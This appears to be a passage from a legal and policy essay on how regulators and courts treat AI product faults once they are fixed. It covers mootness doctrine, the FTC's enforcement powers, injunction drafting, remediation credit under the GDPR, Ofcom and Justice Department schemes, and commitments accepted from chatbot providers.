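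The last overdose, in Yakima in January 1987, had a different cause. A software counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a safety check. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could come on with the turntable in the wrong position. The FDA and the Canadian authorities had hospitals stop routine use until AECL made more thorough repairs, including hardware that could stop the beam independently of the software.

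Blocking only the words quoted in a complaint about a chatbot is much like disabling the arrow key on the Therac-25 radiation machine. It may be a sensible first step, but the model may still give the same advice when a user words the request differently. Attempts to reproduce a chatbot's fault can also fail, as they did with the Therac-25. A tester who sends 600 identical requests learns little about a fault that appears only after a long conversation or a quick correction. The people who saw the failure may know the missing condition, so an investigator should have them repeat exactly what they did.

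An earlier machine, the Therac-20, contained the same editing error, but its hardware prevented overdoses. An independent safeguard can protect people from a fault that nobody has found. A chatbot's filter can do the same, but it is weaker than a hardware lock, particularly when the filter is itself a trained model that makes mistakes.

### Agreeing on changes to AI devices in advance

The FDA now lets makers of AI medical devices get certain future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025) explains that a company can then make the covered changes without a new marketing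 application for each one. Other significant changes still need a new application.

Suppose a company sells software that marks possible tumours on breast X-rays. Its plan allows it to retrain the model with images from new scanners and release the new version if that version finds at least 90% of the tumours in 600 test images not used in training, each showing one tumour, and raises no more false alarms than the old version. The company may release version 4, which finds 92% and raises no more false alarms, but not version 5, which finds 88%. It has to apply again if it wants the software to examine lungs.

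If version 4 later misses a patient's tumour, an investigator can check whether the company followed the plan and what the test showed. A result of 552 successes in 600 is 92%, with a margin of error of about 2.2 percentage points at the usual 95% confidence level, so the true rate could be slightly below 90%. A plan should specify whether the measured rate or the lower end of the confidence interval has to reach the threshold.

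Congress gave these plans a statutory basis in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on them in December 2024, replacing a draft from April 2023, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. The current text is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) dates it to 18 August 2025 and calls the December 2024 version "initial guidance", although that version was also final. A separate draft from August 2024 applies the same idea to devices without AI. The FDA does not appear to have published how many devices have such plans.

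Drug makers have a similar option under section 314.70. The FDA can approve a protocol of tests for a type of manufacturing change, and a company that follows it may be able to report the change in a less demanding category. Such agreements work best when a product has a narrow task and the tester knows the right answers. A general chatbot answers almost any question, so tests agreed in advance could cover dosage advice reasonably well and miss a new fault in the chatbot's advice about suicide.

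### Europe's draft Annex 22

European drug regulators have proposed a stricter approach to AI in medicine factories, for uses such as deciding whether a product passes inspection. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a July 2025 draft by an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. For these critical uses, the draft accepts only models that stay fixed in use and give identical outputs for identical inputs. It says generative AI "should not be used in critical GMP applications", where GMP stands for good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making medicines.

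A manufacturer would have to document any change to the model, the system around it or the process it serves, and justify any decision not to retest. It would also need a way to detect unauthorised changes. It would have to keep test data separate from training data and record how many times it had used the test data, since a team that keeps adjusting a model to the same test can end up with a poor model that scores well.

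A fixed model is easier to investigate because the version in use today is the one that made last month's decision. The requirement for identical outputs also helps investigators reproduce an error, but it does not ensure that the outputs are correct. A model that wrongly accepts an image of a cracked vial will accept that image every time, and may reject the same vial if the camera moves slightly. A model with variable outputs may still make very few mistakes. Only testing on many different inputs can show how common errors are.

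Freezing a model does not stop a company from using it for a task it was not trained for. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool classified the seriousness of production problems. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. At a packaging site, it did not find words such as "sterile" and so rated every problem medium or low, although some were serious. Quality staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. They noticed the error only when they compared several months of results by site. An investigator could make the same comparison with a chatbot's output log.

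Annex 22 is not yet in force. The consultation ended on 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) said in February 2026 that it expected a final text by the end of the year, but EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting in June, put publication in early 2027. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Pharmaceutical Online.

The ban on variable models may not last. In *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA announced a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 on whether safeguards could make adaptive and generative AI acceptable in medicine factories. The agency asked experts how safeguards could remain effective when the underlying model changes, and how a manufacturer could track changes to a model that another company runs in the cloud. A manufacturer that rents a model this way may have no more control over updates than an ordinary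 chatbot user, unless its contract requires the supplier to give notice and keep the old version.

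## Does fixing the product end the case?

Suppose a regulator asks a court for an injunction against the provider whose chatbot told a user to double her dose of blood-pressure medicine. Before the hearing, the provider adds a filter, the dangerous answers stop, and the provider asks the judge to dismiss the case. It argues that an injunction is meant to stop a violation that is happening or likely to happen, and that the judge has nothing left to order because the product no longer violates the law.

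The first premise is right about injunctions, but the regulator may also want a fine or refunds for what the chatbot did before the filter. The second premise is a factual claim that somebody has to prove, and the companies behind Grok could not prove theirs in Amsterdam. Even if both premises are true on the day of the hearing, the conclusion follows only if the fault is unlikely to come back.

### Voluntary cessation

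US federal courts may decide only live disputes. If events outside the courtroom give the claimant everything it could have won, the case is moot and the judge must dismiss it. A company could abuse this rule by stopping the challenged conduct when someone sues and resuming it after the dismissal, so courts apply a stricter test to what they call voluntary cessation.

*United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953) concerned John Hancock, who sat on the boards of three pairs of allegedly competing retailers. Antitrust law forbids serving on the boards of competing companies. After the government sued, he resigned from one board in each pair, and the defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case as moot. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the case was not moot, even though the defendants had sworn not to revive the arrangement. But it upheld the judge's refusal to grant an injunction. For an injunction,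 the government had to show "some cognizable danger of recurrent violation", which is more than the mere possibility of another violation that keeps a case alive.

A company that wants the case dismissed therefore has the burden of showing that the violation cannot reasonably be expected to recur, while a regulator that wants an injunction has to show a real danger that it will. So a company may fail to get the case dismissed and still avoid an injunction.

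*Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000) shows how heavy the company's burden is. A waste-treatment plant in South Carolina had exceeded its permit's mercury limit 489 times. The trial judge imposed a penalty of $405,800 but no injunction, because the plant had largely complied for several years by the time he ruled. An appeals court held that the case was moot, and the company then closed and dismantled the plant. The Supreme Court still refused to treat the case as moot, because the company had kept its permit and the parties disputed whether the closure ruled out further violations.

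In *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fikre* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously allowed an American citizen to continue his lawsuit over being placed on the No Fly List, even though the government had since removed him. The government took Yonas Fikre off the list in 2016 and later declared that he would not go back on it "based on the currently available information". The Court held that this did not meet the government's "formidable burden" of showing that it would not repeat its conduct, because the declaration left open that it might list him again if he did similar things in future, such as attending a particular mosque. The years he had spent off the list did not make up for this gap. The government did not have to admit that it had been wrong to list him.

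### A filter that an engineer can switch off in minutes

A provider that tells a judge "our current filter blocks these requests" gives much the same assurance as the government gave Fikre, because the statement describes today's system and does not cover the next release. A dismantled waste plant would take months to rebuild, but an engineer can switch off a filter in minutes, so a provider that relies on the filter alone should find it hard to have a case dismissed as moot.

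The company would have a better chance of ending the case if it had retrained the model so that dangerous answers stayed rare with the filter off, or if its release software rejected any version without the filter. It would also help to make a binding promise to the regulator, or to give the only copy of the old weights to an outside custodian, which would prevent the company from returning to the old model while preserving the evidence.

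The Supreme Court's cases concern defendants who might choose to resume the conduct they stopped. A chatbot's fault can also return by accident, as Grok's discarded instructions did. Even a sincere promise from the provider is weak evidence that this won't happen, and the provider's release controls are more informative.

A fix may also cover only part of the problem. In *United States v. Concentrated Phosphate Export Association*, a new government regulation barred an association of exporters from bidding for some aid contracts but not others. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the case was not moot, because the members could still act together on contracts where the government said they had to compete. Similarly, adding a filter to a chatbot's website does not end a case about its phone app.

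If the case survives, the judge still has to decide whether an injunction is necessary. Under *W.T. Grant*, the judge can consider whether the provider sincerely intends to comply, how effective the change is and, in some cases, how serious the past violations were. A provider that corrected the fault within a day of the first complaint and has months of clean test results might well avoid an injunction, but one that acted only after a lawsuit and has already let the fault return once probably would not.

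### Shire ViroPharma and the words "is violating"

The provider's argument is much stronger when the FTC brings the case. The words "is violating, or is about to violate" in section 13(b) of the FTC Act require the agency to establish a current or imminent violation.

The FTC accused the drug company ViroPharma, later part of Shire, of flooding the FDA with baseless filings to delay cheaper versions of its antibiotic Vancocin. According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit Limits FTC's Ability to Seek Monetary Damages for Past Conduct*, the FTC did not sue until February 2017, and it conceded that the filings had stopped in 2012 and that Shire had since divested the drug. It argued that a past violation and a reasonable likelihood of similar conduct were enough to sue, which is close to the ordinary test for an injunction under *W.T. Grant*.

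In February 2019 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, rejected this argument. Locke Lord's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2019) quotes the court's view that section 13(b) is limited to its "clear text". The FTC had pointed out that Shire still sold other drugs and so had the incentive and opportunity to do the same again. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Third Circuit Affirms Limit on FTC's Authority to Sue in Federal Court* explains that this was not enough to show that Shire was "about to violate" the law.

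If a chatbot provider in Pennsylvania installs its filter in March and the FTC sues there in June, the agency will need more than saved answers from February. It will need newer answers that show the fault persisting, or specific evidence that the fault is about to return, such as a plan to remove the filter. A court might find the fault's return easier to foresee than in *Shire*, because Shire no longer owned the drug, whereas a chatbot provider still runs the product and controls the filter. But *Shire* suggests that the provider's ability to bring the fault back is not enough by itself.

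### FTC v. Meta: a product that changed after the lawsuit

Shire's conduct had ended before the FTC sued, whereas Meta's apps changed during the case. In December 2020 the FTC alleged that Meta had a monopoly in apps for keeping up with friends and had preserved it by buying Instagram and WhatsApp. The case went to trial in spring 2025, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia issued its decision, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), that November. Judge James Boasberg found that Americans now spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram viewing content from friends. They spent most of their time on the apps watching videos, which they could also do on TikTok or YouTube. He counted those apps as competitors and concluded that Meta had no monopoly. The law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes his remark that each time the court examined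 Meta's apps, "they had changed".

The FTC had argued that a past violation was enough if it was still harming competition. Boasberg thought that this "might be a sensible statutory scheme" but found no support for it in section 13(b). He read the section as requiring the agency to address a current or imminent violation at every stage, under a rising standard of proof: "reason to believe" when it sues, a "proper showing" for a preliminary injunction, and "proper proof" for a permanent one. The FTC therefore had to prove that Meta had monopoly power at the time of the trial.

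The reasoning in *Meta* could also help a provider that repairs a fault, although Meta itself had repaired nothing and denied ever breaking the law. Suppose the FTC sues over the dosage advice while the product is still giving it, and the provider installs an effective filter a month before trial. Under *W.T. Grant*, the provider would have to prove that the fault won't return before a judge could dismiss the case as moot. But under *Meta*, the FTC couldn't get an injunction without proving that the fault is still present or about to return.

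The FTC filed a notice of appeal in January 2026. MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported on 6 October that the agency was still urging the appeals court for the District of Columbia to reinstate the case.

The FTC wrote in its opening brief, quoted in MLex's *US FTC asks appeals court to restart monopoly case against Meta* (2026), that no other court had required proof of a violation "at the time the court reaches a decision". But Boasberg had cited a 2023 ruling from his own district as reaching the same result. The FTC also argues that he confused the question of whether Meta broke the law with the question of what a court should do about it now.

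Twenty-eight states and the District of Columbia support the FTC. The Texas Office of the Attorney General's *Brief for Texas, Alaska, Arkansas, Colorado* (2026) points out that when states or private parties seek antitrust injunctions, courts judge liability on the facts as they stood when the complaint was filed or earlier, then choose a remedy that suits current conditions. It warns that Boasberg's approach rewards defendants for delaying the verdict and for timing their last delivery of documents to show the market when it looks most favourable to them.

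The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) supports Meta. It argues that Congress knew how to include past conduct, because section 5(b) of the same Act, which governs the FTC's own administrative proceedings, covers a company that "has been or is" using unfair methods. In 2021 the FTC asked Congress to add the words "has violated" to section 13(b). The House agreed but the Senate did not act, and a bill introduced on 30 July 2026 proposes the change again. The brief also relies on a 2024 decision in which the appeals court that will hear the *Meta* case read similar words in the law on foreign agents as excluding past violations.

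The wording of the Act favours Meta, and the FTC's request to Congress makes the agency's position awkward. But the precedents settle less than the Chamber suggests, because in *Shire* and the foreign-agents case the conduct had ended years before the government sued. Neither court had to decide what happens when a violation stops between the complaint and the trial.

The states' warning about delay has more force for an AI product than for a social network. Video took years to displace friends' posts on Facebook, and competition with TikTok drove much of the change. A chatbot provider can rewrite a system prompt the week before the evidence closes and restore the old one after the verdict. The Chamber replies that the FTC can ask for a preliminary injunction while the case continues, and that a violation "genuinely poised to recur" still counts as one the company is about to commit. These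 answers help an agency that acts before the fix or finds a plan to reverse it, but they are little help to one whose only evidence is that the provider changed its behaviour shortly before trial without explanation.

Boasberg's test also requires a date. The FTC objected that a trial "is not a fixed point in time", and the Chamber answered that judges go by the evidence in the trial record. That works when a product changes slowly. But a chatbot could change several times during a six-week trial, so the judge would have to set a day on which both sides test the same version.

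### Amazon Prime: payment for what happened before the change

The FTC sued Amazon in June 2023 over its Prime subscription service. It alleged that Amazon had signed people up without their clear consent, then made them go through four pages and six clicks to cancel, a process that Amazon employees called Iliad after Homer's long poem. Amazon had changed the cancellation process two months before the suit, and the FTC said in its complaint that Amazon did so because of pressure from the agency.

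On 17 September 2025, Judge John Chun ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting payment details before disclosing Prime's terms. Eight days later, during the trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, of which $1 billion was a civil penalty and $1.5 billion was for refunds. It settled before the jury could decide whether the old cancellation process was unlawful. The April change could not undo the charges people had already paid while trying to cancel.

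The FTC could demand money because a 2010 statute, the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, specifically covers online subscriptions. Section 19 of the FTC Act lets the agency obtain refunds for violations of such statutes even after the violations have stopped, but it has to sue within three years. No comparable statute covers a chatbot's dangerous advice about doses, so under the *AMG* ruling the FTC would have to start with its own administrative proceedings.

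After *Shire*, Arnold & Porter's *Third Circuit Limits FTC Enforcement Toolkit* (2019) reminded companies that states have their own powers. Virginia's claim for penalties over Grok concerns images that already exist, so even a perfect filter now would not defeat it. But Virginia has to prove what an earlier version of Grok did. The FTC had an easier task with Amazon because screenshots and design documents can show a cancellation page exactly as customers saw it.

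### ChatGPT in Italy: lifted restriction, later fine, annulled decision

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, began investigating ChatGPT after the press reported a bug that occurred on 20 March 2023, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). Ten days after the bug, the Garante restricted the service in Italy. OpenAI then made its privacy policy more visible and gave Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used in training. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports that the Garante allowed the service to return on these terms, and the service returned at the end of April.

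The investigation continued for another year and a half. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million. Lewis Silkin's *OpenAI faces €15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025) reports that the regulator also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The grounds included training ChatGPT on personal data in 2023 without an adequate legal basis. The changes had been enough for the Garante to let ChatGPT operate again, but it still penalised OpenAI for what the company had done before making them.

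A court in Rome suspended the Garante's fine against OpenAI on 21 March 2025 and annulled the decision on 18 March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court relied on a single point of jurisdiction and never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European establishment takes the lead on the company's cross-border processing. OpenAI's Irish company had become responsible for European users in February 2024, during the investigation, which made Ireland's authority the lead. The Garante had tried to keep the violations it considered finished and had passed to Ireland only those that might be continuing.

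OpenAI therefore avoided the fine because its corporate structure had changed, not because it changed ChatGPT in April 2023. The judgment does not support the idea that a fix cancels past violations, but it does show that a regulator can lose jurisdiction as well as evidence during a slow investigation. Unless Italy's Court of Cassation reverses the judgment, the Irish authority will decide whether to pursue the events of 2023, and it would need evidence of how ChatGPT worked then.

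### Writing an order that survives updates

If a court decides an injunction is necessary, the order has to remain useful when the next version arrives. It can forbid a result, require a process or name a feature.

| Type of order | Example for the blood-pressure chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden result | Do not advise users to exceed the dose their doctor prescribed | The provider may not know whether a new version complies |
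| Required process | Before releasing new weights or filters, ask 3,000 dosage questions and keep the answers | The provider can carry out every step and still release a dangerous version |
| Named feature | Keep filter F5 switched on | The provider can leave F5 on and change something else that makes it useless |

An order that forbids a result applies to every later version, as the Amsterdam order does, but companies can object that it is too vague. Rule 65(d) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to describe the forbidden or required acts "in reasonable detail", and not by referring to another document. An order that said "Do not give dangerous medical advice" would probably fail, because doctors disagree about what is dangerous. A ban on advising anyone to exceed a prescribed dose is much clearer. Even then, if a product's answers are partly random, its provider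 cannot promise that it will never give the forbidden one.

A court can reduce this uncertainty by setting a measurable limit, such as forbidden advice in no more than one in 1,000 answers to a defined type of question. The provider can then test a new version before release, and a regulator can test it afterwards. But the limit looks like permission for the remaining cases. A judge might accept that for poor dosage advice, which no filter can eliminate, but could hardly set a permitted rate for images of child sexual abuse.

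An order that requires a process avoids promises about random outputs, but vague wording can make this kind of order unenforceable too. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order that required a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonably designed" data-security programme. The order didn't name a specific act for the laboratory to stop, and a judge enforcing it would have had to decide what was reasonable. The FTC has since written more specific steps into such orders. For a chatbot, an order could specify how many test questions to use, who writes them, which changes require a new test and how long the provider keeps the results.

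An order that names a specific feature is the easiest kind to check, but also the easiest to evade. Amazon's settlement bans a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which people had to press to decline Prime. Under that ban alone, Amazon could have reworded the button and misled people just as much, so the settlement also requires a clear and conspicuous way to decline. With an AI product, naming a feature can even make users less safe. If the order requires a particular filter and the provider develops a better one, the provider has to ask the court before switching, and users go without the better filter in the meantime.

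For most AI products, a court would do best to describe the forbidden result clearly and require a test after specified changes. It should name a feature only as a temporary measure. If the provider follows this process and the forbidden result still appears, the judge can use the test records to help distinguish an honest failure from carelessness. The US Supreme Court has long accepted fairly broad wording when a company has a record of evasion. In *McComb v. Jacksonville Paper Co.* (1949), it held an employer in contempt for underpaying workers in new ways that the order had not specifically listed.

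The order should also establish who may change it, since an order that lasts for many years will apply to products nobody had in mind when the judge signed it. In November 2026, Meta and the FTC were still arguing over who could change a $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020. According to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*, Meta told a federal judge that his court alone had jurisdiction over the settlement.

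## How much credit a fix earns, and how it is checked

A provider that cannot get a case dismissed may still pay a smaller penalty because it fixed the product. Penalty rules that give this remediation credit often also reward a company for reporting itself and for cooperating with investigators, and a company can do one of these without the others. If the provider of the blood-pressure chatbot adds a filter in March and tells no regulator, it has fixed the fault but not reported it. If it hands over its version log when a regulator asks in June, it is cooperating, but it can no longer report itself.

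### Credit for fixing, reporting and cooperating

Article 83(2) of the GDPR lists the factors an authority must weigh when it sets a fine. Article 99(7) of the AI Act, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, uses similar wording.

| | Fixing | Reporting itself | Cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and AI Act | Action to reduce the harm people suffered | Whether, and how fully, the company notified the authority | Cooperation to remedy the breach and limit its effects |
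| Ofcom's penalty guidelines | Timely steps to end the breach, and steps to remedy its consequences | Not among the listed factors | Extent of cooperation, with a separate discount for settling |
| US Justice Department's policy | Needed for the guaranteed benefits | Needed for a guaranteed decision not to prosecute | Needed for the guaranteed benefits |

The European wording on fixes concerns harm that people have already suffered. A new filter protects later users but doesn't help someone who has already doubled her dose on the product's advice. To earn full credit, a provider might have to search its output log for people who received that advice and warn them. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on fines, a measure is also more likely to reduce the fine if the company took it before learning of an investigation.

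Schedule 13 to the *Online Safety Act 2023* requires Ofcom to take into account any steps a company has taken to comply or to remedy its failure. Neither the Act nor Ofcom's *Penalty guidelines* (2017) sets a percentage reduction for those steps. The guidelines give percentages only for settling, where the company admits the breach and accepts a shorter procedure. The discount is up to 30% before Ofcom issues its provisional notice, 20% after the notice but before the company's written reply, and 10% after that. Ofcom applies this discount last, so a company facing a £1 million penalty after credit for its fix could pay £700,000 by settling before the provisional notice.

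In one early case under the Act, Ofcom fined Itai Tech £50,000 for running the AI undressing site Undress.cc without effective age checks. In setting the amount, Ofcom took into account that the company had blocked UK users soon after the investigation opened. Slaughter and May's *How does Ofcom set penalties under the OSA?* contrasts this with a £1 million fine on another provider, AVS, for similar failings. But AVS had also persistently failed to engage with Ofcom, so the difference does not show how much the block reduced Itai Tech's fine. A block on UK addresses leaves the tool unchanged for everyone else, and the company can lift it in minutes. Ofcom closed the case but is still monitoring the site, according to *Investigation whether Itai Tech Ltd has failed to comply*.

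A company that wants credit for an early fix needs proof of when the fix went live. Youngtek Solutions told Ofcom that it had introduced age checks on its pornography site TNAflix.com on 25 July 2025, the day the duty took effect. According to Ofcom's *Youngtek Solutions Ltd confirmation decision* (2026), officials captured the site with no check at 16:12 that day and found one when they looked again on 31 July. Youngtek suggested that the update had not yet reached everyone, but it produced no timestamped screenshot and no confirmation from its age-check supplier.

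Ofcom rejected that explanation, but it shortened the breach on this site to the one day it had observed a breach, and reduced the proposed fine. A version log could have shown what happened between the two captures. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* records that Youngtek still had to pay £500,000 for failings across its sites, some of which lasted until 22 September. Ofcom imposed no daily penalties because the breach had ended.

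### One penalty under the Justice Department's scheme

American prosecutors set credit as a percentage. Since March 2026, one policy has covered all federal corporate crime except antitrust violations. The Department of Justice's *Voluntary Self Disclosure and Monitor Selection Policies* summarises the policy's three parts.

Suppose a company sells the blood-pressure chatbot to American hospitals. Its managers tell customers that the product passed every medical test, although they know nobody ran the tests. The company makes $6 million from this fraud. Under the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges consult when they set fines, the range is $40 million to $80 million. In practice the range falls when a company reports itself, cooperates or accepts responsibility, but this example keeps it fixed for simplicity.

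| What the company does | Likely treatment | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Promptly reports the fraud before the Department knows, cooperates fully and fixes the problem | Part I: no prosecution | None, but it gives up the $6 million and compensates the hospitals |
| Reports in good faith after a newspaper has exposed the fraud, then cooperates fully and fixes the problem | Part II: an agreement not to prosecute, lasting under three years, with no outside monitor | $10 million to $20 million |
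| Stays silent until a subpoena arrives, then cooperates fully and fixes the problem | Part III: prosecutors decide | At least $20 million |
| Fixes the chatbot but withholds evidence | Part III: prosecutors decide, and may start higher in the range | Up to $80 million |

Part II takes 50% to 75% off the low end of the range, so $40 million would fall to between $10 million and $20 million. Part III caps the reduction at 50%, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *DOJ Releases First Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). If a patient died, prosecutors could treat the severity of the harm as an aggravating circumstance, and the company in the first row would lose its guarantee.

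A company that reports too late and one that waits for a subpoena could both pay $20 million. Until March 2026, the late reporter would have received a fixed 75% reduction and paid $10 million. The late reporter still gets better terms, because under the policy it would normally receive an agreement without a monitor.

Some companies decide not to report at all. Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *The Disclosure Calculus*, explain that these companies expect that the Department may never find out, and that they can still earn a substantial reduction if it does. Under an earlier version of the policy, the aircraft-services company AAR and the chemicals company Albemarle each got 45% off, although neither had made a report that counted as both timely and voluntary. At that rate the silent company in the example would pay $22 million and also give up its $6 million profit, a total of $28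 million. If q is the chance of discovery, silence costs less on average than the $6 million it would pay after reporting itself when:

28q < 6, or q < 0.21

Leaving aside legal costs and compensation, the company saves money by keeping quiet if it estimates the chance of discovery at below 21%. A quiet fix makes discovery less likely, because new users no longer encounter the fault.

The Department of Justice's 2025 *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* requires more than a patch. It defines remediation to include finding the root cause, disciplining those responsible, keeping business records and forbidding their improper deletion. According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, these standards did not change in 2026. In the example, adding a filter would not be enough. The company would also have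 to find out why its managers lied about the tests.

### Rule 407 and the patch note

Companies also worry that a claimant will present a fix to the jury as an admission of fault. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, if a company takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, nobody may use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in the product or its design, or the need for a warning. A judge may still admit it for another purpose, such as contradicting a witness or, if the company disputes the point, showing who controlled the product or that a precaution was feasible.

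The committee that drafted the rule gave two reasons for it. The first is that a repair is weak evidence of fault, since careful people also make changes after an accident they could not have foreseen. The second, which the committee considered more important, is that the rule encourages safety measures. Without it, a company might delay a repair until the lawsuit was over.

Suppose the woman in Ohio took the double dose on 3 March and the provider extended its dosage filter, F5, to American users two days later. The patch note reads, "Fixed an issue where the assistant could advise users to exceed a prescribed dose." She can't use the note to prove that the chatbot was defective, but if an engineer testifies that no filter could have caught such advice, she can probably use the note to dispute that.

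Rule 407 covers only measures taken after the injury. F5 had been live in Europe since 24 February, so she can use that version log entry to argue that the provider should have protected American users too. If a man in Texas receives the same advice on 10 March because the filter missed his wording, the patch note predates his injury, so the rule does not keep it out of his case.

A patch note that explains the cause of a fault is riskier for a company than one that only announces the repair, because several federal appeals courts have held that Rule 407 does not protect a company's investigation after an accident itself. Lawyers may therefore prefer a phrase like "various safety improvements", which helps neither users nor investigators. But vague wording hides less from a claimant than the company might hope, because Rule 407 limits what a jury may hear and does not excuse the company from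 handing over its release records before trial.

State rules can differ. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court held that the state's version of the rule does not apply to strict product liability, where the claimant need not prove negligence. The court doubted that a mass producer would risk many more lawsuits by leaving a product dangerous just to keep one improvement out of evidence. Claimants in the ChatGPT cases coordinated in San Francisco may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later safety changes to support their strict-liability claims.

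Rule 407 also does not exclude evidence about the old version of a product. A snapshot of W8 from before the repair shows what the chatbot was like when the woman used it, and her expert can present the results of tests on that snapshot to the jury.

### Commitments in place of a finding

A fix can earn enough credit to close the case. Under Article 71 of the Digital Services Act, a company under investigation may offer commitments, and the European Commission may make them binding and declare that there are no grounds for further action. The Commission can reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if it supplied incomplete or misleading information. It can also fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking a commitment. In August 2024 the Commission closed its case on TikTok Lite's rewards programme this way, 105 days after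 opening it. TikTok committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round that commitment.

It is easy to check that a company has removed a programme, but much harder to check that it has improved a model. In June 2025, Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, opened a case against the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. It said that DeepSeek gave users too little warning that its chatbot can produce false statements, known as hallucinations. According to GALA's *Transparency of information and generative artificial intelligence*, the site's only warning was that answers were "for reference only", and it was not in Italian.

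The authority accepted DeepSeek's commitments on 16 December 2025. DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the box where users type, and another on the registration page. It also promised an extra warning in conversations on sensitive subjects such as medicine, an Italian translation of its terms, and technical work to reduce hallucinations. Anyone in Italy can open the site and look for the permanent warning. To check the medical warning, a tester has to ask many differently worded health questions, because the warning depends on the system detecting the subject.

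The promise to reduce hallucinations is the hardest to verify. GALA describes better data filtering, further training and access to outside sources, but no target hallucination rate, so even if DeepSeek does all this work, there is no agreed number for judging the result. The deadline is also unclear, since GALA gives 90 days and The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* gives 120.

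The Italian Competition Authority (2026) closed similar cases against the French company Mistral and the Turkish owner of the chatbot service NOVA AI. It made no finding of infringement in any of the three cases. Its decision does not bind other regulators. Italy's communications authority declined to give an opinion on DeepSeek because it thought the chatbot might fall under the Digital Services Act. It reserved the right to act itself.

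In the UK, a revised risk assessment was enough to end a case against Snap over My AI, a chatbot built into Snapchat. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, taking the provisional view that Snap had not properly assessed the privacy risks before launch, particularly for children. A final notice could have made Snap stop processing UK users' data for My AI. Snap revised the assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO announced that the new version complied with the law and that Snap had shown it had put appropriate protections in place.

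That was a sensible basis for letting the chatbot continue, but it did little for people who had used My AI in its first months, since data-protection law requires this kind of assessment before the processing starts. An assessment describes risks and planned protections, so someone still has to test the chatbot to find out whether the protections work.

Private parties can agree on something similar. Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that its chatbot Claude reproduced their song lyrics. In January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved an agreement that settled part of their request for a preliminary injunction. Anthropic agreed to keep its existing safeguards against reproducing lyrics and to apply them to new models. It may change the safeguards as long as it does not materially reduce their effectiveness. If the publishers report that the safeguards are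 not working, Anthropic must investigate and say how it will respond, and the judge can resolve disputes. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and the rest of the lawsuit continued.

This agreement still applies when Anthropic changes models, and Anthropic can replace a filter with a better one without asking permission. Its weakness is that it sets no numerical baseline. To prove a material reduction in the safeguards' effectiveness in 2026, the publishers would need to know how often the safeguards worked in January 2025. The parties could have measured that by running a few thousand lyric requests on the day they signed and saving the answers.

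### The case for credit and the case against it

The best argument for giving credit is that it gets faults fixed sooner. If a company gets nothing for a repair, it may leave the fault in place while its lawyers argue that there is no fault. Credit also lets an authority take on more cases. In *Our approach to online safety supervision and compliance*, Ofcom notes that investigations can take significant time and resources, and that informal engagement is sometimes enough. Ofcom gave efficiency as a reason for setting aside part of its case against X in October 2026. The Department of Justice (2026) says that self-reporting lets it pursue guilty individuals quickly and obtain justice for victims.

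It is hard to know how much the prospect of credit speeds up repairs, because companies have other reasons to make them, including bad publicity and the risk of further lawsuits. Generous credit for a fix made after an investigation opens may also persuade a company to wait until it is caught. The remedy is to reduce credit steeply the longer a company waits. The Justice Department's scheme does this only partly, since a company that reports late can end up with the same fine as one that never reports.

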